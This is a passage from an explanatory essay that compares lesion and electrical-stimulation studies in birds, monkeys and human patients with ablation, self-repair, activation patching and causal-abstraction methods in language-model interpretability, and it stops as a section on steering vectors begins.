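To find out what happens during the two silent days, the team destroyed Nif on one side through an implanted electrode while recording from HVC. In four of eleven birds, the lesion removed more than 80% of Nif. Activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after about an hour, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and the pattern of activity in HVC had largely returned. Relearning through practice is unlikely to explain the recovery, because the birds that had lost Nif on both sides sang almost normally as soon as they resumed singing, and in the recorded birds the timing of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight.

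Otchy and colleagues suggest that the neurons in HVC adjusted to the loss of input from Nif. In their computer model, HVC is a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without signals from Nif, many neurons fail to reach the threshold for firing, and the song slows down or breaks off. If each neuron then gradually lowers its threshold until it fires as often as before, the chain works again. The real birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early before recovering. In this account, Nif's input was something like the constant 10 in the earlier example, and HVC eventually adjusted to its absence.

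They call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies such information. The label applies to one behaviour at a time. Motor cortex seems to be permissive for performing the lever task, but rats need it to learn the task. The circuit that performs the movement in rats is unknown, so the evidence for the explanation involving downstream areas comes mainly from the birds.

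Temporary silencing leaves the brain little time to compensate, but these results show that the early deficit may include the temporary failure of areas that could otherwise perform the task. They also complicate the dispute over area LIP. The monkeys' bias faded while the silenced neurons stayed silent, either because other neurons took over LIP's function or because they recovered from suddenly losing its input. The monkeys' choices alone are not enough to tell which happened.

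### Backup heads

Language models can compensate much faster. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified 26 that account for most of its performance on the indirect object identification task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to draw attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The intact model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

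For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged a head's activation over versions of each sentence template with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. This average preserves the grammar and the information that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name.

When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, now wrote the right name to the output. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, but the others had not. One of the others had tended to copy the name of the subject. The model's weights had not changed. The later heads behaved differently in the same pass through the network because the name movers' output was missing from the residual stream. The finches' recovery, by contrast, took hours to days and probably involved lasting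 changes to neurons.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it does not rely too much on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout.

Part of the compensation comes from two "negative" heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to counteract, so they lower the score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair in this task to them. The backup heads instead take over the work of the removed heads, so "self-repair", the usual term for all of this compensation, covers at least two processes.

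### Repair in ordinary text

A few templates about Mary and John might be a special case. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, the amount by which its own output raises the score of the correct next token. If nothing else in the model changed, resampling the head would lower that score by about the same amount. They defined

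self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda removed each head of the model Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens of text, and also tested other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

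Possibly 30% of the repair involves no other head or MLP at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a useful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor, S′, is smaller too and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing downstream of it, the change is

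Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S is 2% larger than S′. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. More than a third of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, but only because of division by a smaller number. The choice of ablation also affects this. In one head that the researchers examined closely, the factor shrank on about 91% of the relevant tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

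More recent work suggests that some self-repair may be a by-product of the layers' normal behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and began to appear at about 21%.

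The researchers also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer in such a model leaves the next layer with less to cancel, so the total effect may be smaller than expected from the ablated layer's own contribution. This cannot be the whole explanation for self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern between layers.

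### Do language models break down as people do?

Researchers can use ablation to ask whether a language model is organised like the brain. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a network for the form of language, such as grammar, that is separate from the regions for reasoning and knowledge of the world. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the same division in five models. They found a circuit for each of ten tasks, five about form and five about reasoning or knowledge. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can still perform a task when everything else is ablated.

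Circuits for form overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and knowledge. Circuits for different form tasks also overlapped little with one another, so there was no single network for form that was dissociated from reasoning and knowledge. The researchers then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. A division appeared on this measure, since form circuits did better on other form tasks than on reasoning or knowledge tasks. Whether the models resemble the brain in this respect thus depends on the measure of similarity.

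Roll and colleagues compared the errors of damaged language models with those of people with aphasia. They took five models with about a billion parameters each and damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time, setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its weights to zero. They gave each damaged model 20 prompts adapted from a clinical test, with tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase. They then used another language model, which they had checked against human experts, to mark which of 21 symptoms appeared in each of 112,426 outputs. They used the same model to score 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, of which 5,000 were by people with aphasia and 1,000 by healthy speakers.

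Damage to MLPs caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and damage to attention did so in 56.8%. The kinds of symptoms differed more clearly. MLP damage tended to produce vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while attention damage affected fluency and word form relatively more. The contrast appeared in all three model families, and also when the researchers replaced weights with their average instead of zero. But both kinds of damage produced a wide mixture of symptoms, so the difference is one of degree rather than a division into modules.

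The human texts had a very different mixture:

| Symptom | Human texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Among the texts that speech therapists scored, 50 of the 306 by humans matched a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 by models did. The models always produced their most likely next token, which encourages loops, so the last row of the table probably exaggerates the difference. Some earlier work reported that lesioned models reproduce particular types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues found that certain lesions resembled certain types more than others, but these resemblances were much smaller than the differences from human patients. They call their lesions a "controlled stress test" because removing weights can put a model into states that never arose in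 training.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a less direct method. They added random noise to the weights of single layers in a 13-billion-parameter language model, rather than removing weights, and had it name pictures and complete sentences. Using data from stroke patients (214 for naming and 184 for sentence completion), they trained a statistical model to predict the location of brain damage from a patient's errors. They then applied the statistical model to the language model's errors and compared the predicted damage with the actual damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than with randomly chosen patients in 67.1% of naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence conditions, but the average improvement in correlation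 was small (0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences).

This result says little about the inside of the language model. The statistical model had learned from patients which errors go with which damage, and the comparison group consisted of patients with those errors. An invented list of errors could have passed the same test. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge something close to this: the link they found between types of error and brain pathways may be inherited from the patients' data. They also warn that a model's failure to answer may reflect a general collapse, whereas patients often fail to answer because they cannot retrieve a word. (Two members of the team have stakes in companies that hold patents related to the method.)

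General collapse is an even greater concern in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. A statistical model predicted each person's brain activity from a language model's activations on the same text. They then identified weights that mattered for all three languages, set the top 1% of them to zero and repeated the prediction. Across six language models, the correlation between predicted and actual activity fell by 60.32%.

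But the lesion also ruined the models' ability to predict text. In one of them, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing at random from that model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 150,000. Damage this severe would probably have harmed almost any useful property of the model's activations. Cui and colleagues compared the lesion with removing random weights, which controls for how much they removed but not for how much harm it did. They say that general damage could explain part of the result, and suggest comparing lesions that harm the model's language ability equally.

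Their smaller lesions are more informative. When they removed weights that mattered mainly for one language, the models still worked reasonably well, but their predictions of brain activity worsened most for native speakers of that language. General damage cannot easily explain why the most affected group changed with the language targeted, so the result is evidence about which weights the predictions depend on. The lesions were in the models, so they cannot show what the listeners' brains need to understand a story.

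### When removal changes nothing

Studies of eye movements show that removing a single part can be misleading. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes how animals recover after permanently losing either structure but have lasting deficits after losing both. Someone who removed only one structure at a time might conclude that neither was important. Incomplete removal can cause the same mistake. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, notes that sparing part of the target area can be enough to preserve some of the behaviour.

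Larger language models may have more redundancy of this kind. When Roll and colleagues ablated a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected no symptoms. Damaging 25% of one type of MLP weight across several layers, however, produced repetition loops in 41% of outputs.

The obvious remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, which have about 67 million possible subsets. They could test only some of these, by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. The circuit and the model performed alike after randomly chosen subsets were removed. But when the researchers searched for subsets that would make a difference, they found some for which the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were up to 3.09 apart,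 or 87% of the intact model's score. The full model could evidently use components that the circuit left out.

The measured effect of removing a part can thus depend on the state of the other parts, which is called an interaction effect. Shapley values account for this by averaging a part's effect over many combinations of intact and removed parts, but this requires many more experiments.

A deficit therefore shows that a behaviour depends on a part given how the part was removed, what state the other parts were in, and how much time had passed since the loss. A part may still matter even if removing it causes no deficit. Like the name movers, it may normally help produce the behaviour but have a replacement that takes over when it is removed.

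## Activation patching: swapping internal states between runs

In activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a component's state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. This is more selective than ablation, which removes everything a component contributes and so doesn't show which missing information caused a drop in performance.

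### One pair of prompts and three runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The model first runs on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and then on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run), and the experimenter saves the activations from both. In a third run, the model processes one of the prompts again, but the experimenter overwrites a chosen component's activation with the one saved from the other prompt. Later layers compute from the altered state.

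Suppose the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The experimenter copies the output of one MLP from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises to 2. The normalised score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

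The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The model's activations on the Colosseum prompt carry information about the landmark, the language of the sentence, and the fact that it concerns a location. The Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, so swapping activations between the two helps locate where the model stores the landmark. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead help locate where the model stores the language.

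The logit difference is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, but it can give a misleadingly high score to a patch that merely damages the model. In this example, a patch that made Rome and Paris equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

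### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run, and noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run. Noising is resample ablation with a donor input that the experimenter chose deliberately, and its score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose parts A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the output is on if A or B is on. Switching A off in the clean run has no effect because B is still on, so noising A gives 0. Switching A on in the corrupted run turns the output on, so denoising A gives 1. If the output instead requires both A and B, noising A gives 1 and denoising A gives 0.

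Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Both results depend on what the rest of the model is doing. In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the head's clean output can't restore the behaviour if "Peace" is missing. The neuron is sufficient only because the clean state supplied by the experimenter already reflects everything computed before it, including the head's copying.

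### The interaction effect

The gap between the two results has an exact formula. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component. Y(a′, M(a)) is the output when the model runs on a′ but M has the state it had on a. Then

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction as

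INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

and it follows that

noising effect = denoising effect + INT

In their terms, which come from causal mediation analysis, the denoising effect is the "pure indirect effect" and the noising effect is the "natural indirect effect". For part A in three small circuits, the numbers are:

| Output | Y(a) | Y(a′, A(a)) | Y(a, A(a′)) | Y(a′) | Denoising | INT | Noising |
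|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The interaction is negative when B can substitute for A and positive when A depends on B. When the two contributions are additive, the interaction is zero and both methods give the same result.

The denoising and noising effects each correctly measure what M does while the rest of the model is in a particular state. The denoising effect is called "pure", but it is not a truer measure of M's importance than the noising effect. If the experimenter swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the two effects also swap, apart from their signs.

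The residual stream makes some interaction almost inevitable in transformers. M adds its output to a stream that also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Patching M leaves this other part, the bypass, unchanged. Later layers receive only the sum and process it nonlinearly, so the effect of changing M depends on what the bypass contains.

Suppose M and the bypass each contribute 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and the later layers square the sum. The clean output is 4, the corrupted output is 0, and either patched run gives 1. The denoising effect is therefore 1 and the noising effect is 3, which leaves an interaction of 2. More generally,

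INT = δ_M × H × δ_B

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in M and in the bypass between the two inputs, and H is the average curvature of the later computation. (In a real model δ_M and δ_B are vectors and H is a matrix.) In the example, the curvature of the square is 2, so INT = 1 × 2 × 1. If the later layers responded in a straight line, H would be zero and so would the interaction. The formula also implies that the interaction should be small when the two prompts are very similar.

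### How much the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both effects and calculated the correlation between the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect object identification (the task about Mary and John), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, it fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. In a task about choosing a later year, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

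Individual heads show where the disagreement comes from. The effects below are measured in logit difference and averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts run through GPT-2 small. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names.

| Head (layer.head) | Role | Denoising | INT | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
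| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the score of the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Of the model's 144 heads, head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising. A researcher using only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the model's performance. Noising makes name movers seem less important because other heads also promote the right name in the clean run, and backup heads can compensate for a missing name mover.

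A researcher using only denoising, by contrast, would probably overlook head 5.5. Its clean state carries information about which name occurs twice, which later heads normally use to avoid copying that name. But the corrupted sentence mentions neither Mary nor John, so the later heads have neither name to copy, and restoring head 5.5's clean state has almost no effect.

Swapping the two names would bring the rankings closer together, but both sentences would then contain a repeated name. The patch would no longer test whether a head helps to detect the repetition, which is part of the mechanism, and even noising would then leave head 5.5 out of the top 26. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that they have found every important part.

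### Patching groups of components

When an experimenter patches several components together, their effects may not add up. For two components,

joint noising effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

In the "A or B" circuit, noising either part alone doesn't affect performance, but noising both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. In the "A and B" circuit, noising either part alone lowers performance by 1, and so does noising both, so the cross-interaction is −1. Larger groups have a term for every pair, every triple and so on.

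In GPT-2 small, the circuit for indirect object identification has 26 attention heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the states of these heads with states from prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing the states of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the 26 had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts cannot explain the result.

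This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. If it is, replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. If the circuit's heads have already been replaced, replacing the others raises the logit difference by 1.08, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which experiments on single heads could not have revealed.

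Patching can also underestimate the importance of parts whose functions overlap. In the task about years, ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Changing the donor

Patching is better suited than ablation to studying the content of internal states, because the experimenter can choose what to put in and check whether the output changes to match. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used prompts with patterns of three arbitrary words. In some prompts the third word repeated the first (the rule ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). The model saw some examples and then had to complete a new pattern. Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time with one ABA example and almost always right with ten.

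Wessel saved the states of 16 selected attention heads, out of the model's 208, during runs with ten examples and copied them into runs with no examples. The prompts without examples contained only the first two words of a pattern, which did not indicate the rule. The patch raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. Patching random heads gave less than 1% accuracy for ABA. With the selected heads patched, the same two words led to different answers depending on which rule the donor run had followed.

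The donor prompt ended in the same two words, so the patch could simply have carried over the answer. Wessel tested this with donors that followed the same rule but used entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that seem to work out the rule raised accuracy on one-example ABA prompts from 60% to 83%, whether or not the words matched. The states from donors with different words could not have contained the answer, so they probably carried something like the rule. In Gemma, the patch lost about a third of its effect when the words differed, so the states of its heads probably also carry some information about particular words.

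### Patching part of a state

A head or layer often carries several pieces of information at once, and swapping its whole state replaces them all. If a variable corresponds to a direction across many neurons, the experimenter needs to swap the state along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

Let h_b be the state in the run that receives the patch (the base run) and h_s the state in the donor run. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

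h = h_b + v × (v · (h_s − h_b))

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with h_b = (1, 3), h_s = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The difference h_s − h_b is (3, −1), and its component along v is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. Adding 1 × v to h_b gives the patched state, (1.6, 3.8). Its position along v is now 4, as in the donor run, and its position at right angles to v has not changed, although neither neuron has the value it had in the donor run.

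*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, published in 2023, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding such directions by training. For several directions at once, the formula becomes

h = h_b + WᵀDW(h_s − h_b)

W is a matrix that rotates the state into new coordinates. D keeps the coordinates the experimenter wants to swap and sets the others to zero. Training changes only W and leaves the network's own weights fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

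To train W, the researcher needs a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. Suppose a network receives four objects, arranged as a left pair and a right pair, and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes a variable L, which records whether the left pair matches, and a variable R, which does the same for the right pair, and then compares L with R.

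Now take a base input in which both pairs match and a donor in which the left pair does not. Copying L from the donor into the algorithm changes the answer from yes to no. DAS looks for a W that makes the network give the same new answer when the experimenter swaps the corresponding coordinates. The training loss is

loss = −Σ log p(y* | base input, patch)

where y* is the algorithm's answer after the swap. The researcher then measures how often the network and the algorithm agree on new pairs of inputs, a figure called interchange intervention accuracy.

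If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In a small network trained on this task, researchers could not find L and R in separate groups of neurons but did find them after a rotation.

### How a swap can support a claim about content

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this method to much the same conditions for representation as Millière and Buckner report: information, use and the possibility of error. Suppose the coordinates for L differ reliably between matching and non-matching pairs, and so carry information about whether the left pair matches. If the experimenter inserts the "match" state when the left pair doesn't match, and the network answers as if it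 did, that is evidence that the network uses this information. There is also then a sense in which the state misrepresents the input.

A good alignment can be compatible with more than one account of what the aligned states represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments in two tasks, one about equality and the other about whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". When the researchers examined the aligned states more closely, they found that those for entailment broke down into parts that represented the identity of the words, while those for equality did not break down into representations of the objects. The entailment network may therefore have stored which words it had seen, although the alignment alone suggested that it had stored a relation between them.

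Errors are also hard to interpret. Suppose a network treats one non-matching pair as if it matched. It could be described as representing equality and making a mistake, or as correctly representing a slightly different relation under which this pair counts as matching. The second description fits every intervention perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may still explain more, for example because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it. Swapping states cannot establish those reasons on its own.

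### Any algorithm can fit any network

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to find the variables. A network might instead store a variable along a curve or in some more complicated form, which a more flexible map might find. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, if there is no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The test then can't distinguish which of those algorithms a network uses.

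The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network solves the task, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that different inputs produce different states in every layer. A layer's state therefore identifies the entire input, and a flexible map can work out any variable of the algorithm from it. After the swap, the map's inverse can produce whatever state leads to the required answer, so the map itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

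Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on networks that could not do the task. In Pythia language models with random weights, agreement with an algorithm for indirect object identification reached 100%. The smallest trained models, which failed at the task, could also be aligned with the algorithm. Restricting the map to a rotation avoids this problem, but may miss information that a network uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between model and algorithm doesn't by itself show where each variable is.

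One reply is that a map may exist but not be learnable from a limited number of examples, or not work on new ones. The 2025 experiments support this, since the flexible map for indirect object identification failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Researchers can therefore require a map to work on inputs that differ substantially from the training data. Training the same kind of map on a random network would be another useful control.

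Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all of these algorithms. But they argue that an explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a model compares a price with two limits, the same variables should still work when the currency changes from dollars to lira. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's answers to such variations. There is no reason to expect the same of variables found with a map that has only memorised suitable states.

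They also argue for linear maps because later parts of a network can easily read information stored along a direction. In 2025, they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. It is therefore reasonable to try linear maps first, but they may not work for every variable.

### Linear maps can mislead too

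Some of the same researchers later found that restricting the map isn't a complete solution either. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "The woman next to the counter" is followed by "are". Using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, they found a direction in the model Pythia-1B that seemed to implement the rule. Copying the state along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely.

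A toy model whose state has two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is −3 for masculine subjects and 3 for feminine ones, and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the coordinate is negative and plural if positive. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −1 in every sentence. The state is (−3, −1) for "man" and (3, −1) for "woman".

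A swap can also be made along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by (6, 0), so the formula adds (3, 3) to the state for "man". The result is (0, 2), which produces a plural verb. The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, although the undisturbed model has no connection between the two. A more general linear map makes this easier because it can read along one direction and write along another, while a rotation must use the same direction for both.

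The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis than the rule about gender. To add 27 and 64, a model might use a variable that records whether to carry a 1. In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers found a subspace that behaved like this variable. Copying in its state from a sum without a carry tended to lower the answer by 10, for example from 91 to 81. Yet removing the subspace reduced accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing random subspaces of the same size. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, but the simplest explanation is that the model normally adds without using this subspace.

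Researchers had already disagreed about how to interpret such cases. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can combine a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly lie along directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses them is not necessarily misleading. The 2026 paper largely avoids this dispute by examining whether the two directions are causally related in the undisturbed model.

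Unpatched states can help answer that question. In genuine subject-verb agreement, the unpatched states for singular and plural sentences already lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the two verb forms. In the gender example, they all lie on the singular side and cross the boundary only when patched.

### What a successful patch supports

Patching can only find components whose states differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not a part that detects that the answer should be a country. That part's state is the same in both runs, though it might still be essential for completing either prompt.

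A high score in activation patching also doesn't show that a component computes the signal it carries. The component may only collect or amplify signals from earlier layers, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching*. To look for the source, they copy the weights of single components, rather than activations, into a base model from a version of it trained further to follow instructions. This can reveal which weight changes help to produce the new ability, but it requires two models with the same architecture.

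A successful denoising patch therefore shows that a state carries enough of the difference between two inputs to change the answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. A successful noising patch shows that the clean run depends on that difference at the patched component. Showing that the state represents a landmark, a rule or an equality takes further evidence, such as donors that share only the supposed content and tests on new kinds of input. Wessel's donors with different words are a good example, although they cover only two simple rules. Even a well-supported result about Rome and Paris might not hold for other cities, or for the same cities when the question is worded differently.

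## Steering and electrical stimulation: adding activity

A surgeon with an electrode can add activity at a chosen spot in the brain, although nobody can copy a pattern of activity from one brain state into another, as activation patching does in a model. The closest equivalent in an artificial network is steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Either method can show that extra activity of some kind is enough to produce a movement, a judgment or a report, but other evidence is needed to show that the system normally produces them that way.

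### Penfield's patients

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on people with epilepsy from the 1930s onwards. He wanted to remove the tissue where seizures began without damaging movement or speech. His patients stayed awake under local anaesthetic while he touched the exposed cortex with an electrode and asked them what they noticed. Stimulating some points made a hand move or the skin tingle, and stimulating the back of the brain made patients see lights. In the language areas, the current interrupted speech, and patients could not name a picture until he took the electrode away. Adding activity can therefore disrupt a function as well as trigger one, which is also true of TMS.

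Stimulating the temporal lobe made about 40 of 520 patients hear voices or music, or see scenes that seemed to come from their past. Penfield recalled stimulating the same point in one woman's brain some thirty times while trying to mislead her, and she heard the same tune each time. He concluded that he had activated a stored record of experience. Later researchers were more doubtful, partly because they couldn't check most of the scenes against real events. The repeated tune is good evidence that current at that point was enough to make her hear it. But the current may have triggered activity elsewhere, especially in a brain prone to seizures, so we can't conclude that the memory was stored at the point he stimulated.

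### Shifting a monkey's judgment

Penfield's electrode excited a large, mixed population of cells, and he had no scale on which to measure a patient's experience. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, addressed both problems by stimulating small groups of similar neurons in monkeys that were judging motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the design. The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved together in one direction and the rest moved at random. They then looked at one of two lights to indicate the direction. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

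In area MT, neurons that respond best to the same direction of motion lie together in columns. The researchers chose sites where this preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres. They applied 10-microampere pulses at 200 per second. An earlier study suggested that this current would directly excite cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode. The dots moved in either the preferred direction or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the current was on for exactly as long as the dots were visible.

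The current made the monkeys choose the preferred direction more often. If it had merely disturbed their vision, they would have made more mistakes in both directions. Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted choices towards the preferred direction.

The dots provide a scale for the size of the effect. Let p be the probability of choosing the preferred direction and C the percentage of dots moving together, with a minus sign if they move in the opposite direction. S is 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. A logistic curve for the monkey's choices is

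log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bC + dS

The current then has the same effect as raising C by d/b. For example, if b is 0.1 and d is 0.77, the monkey chooses as if an extra 7.7% of the dots had moved in the preferred direction. The shift was 7.7% at one of the real sites and 20.1% at another.

Several findings make it unlikely that the current simply pushed the eyes one way. The eye movement the monkey used to report the preferred direction varied from site to site. The effect shrank greatly or vanished when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. In one case, two sites only 250 micrometres apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

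Chemical lesions in MT made monkeys three to eight times less sensitive to motion, but MT might have been merely permissive, like Nif in the finches, supplying a steady input that other areas need. The stimulation experiment rules this out, because a steady input would not explain why the effect of the current depended on the preferred direction of the stimulated cells. Together with the recordings and lesions, this is strong evidence that monkeys use the direction signals in MT for this task. We still don't know whether the current made them see motion or only changed their decision.

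### Adding a vector to a model

In steering, the experimenter replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

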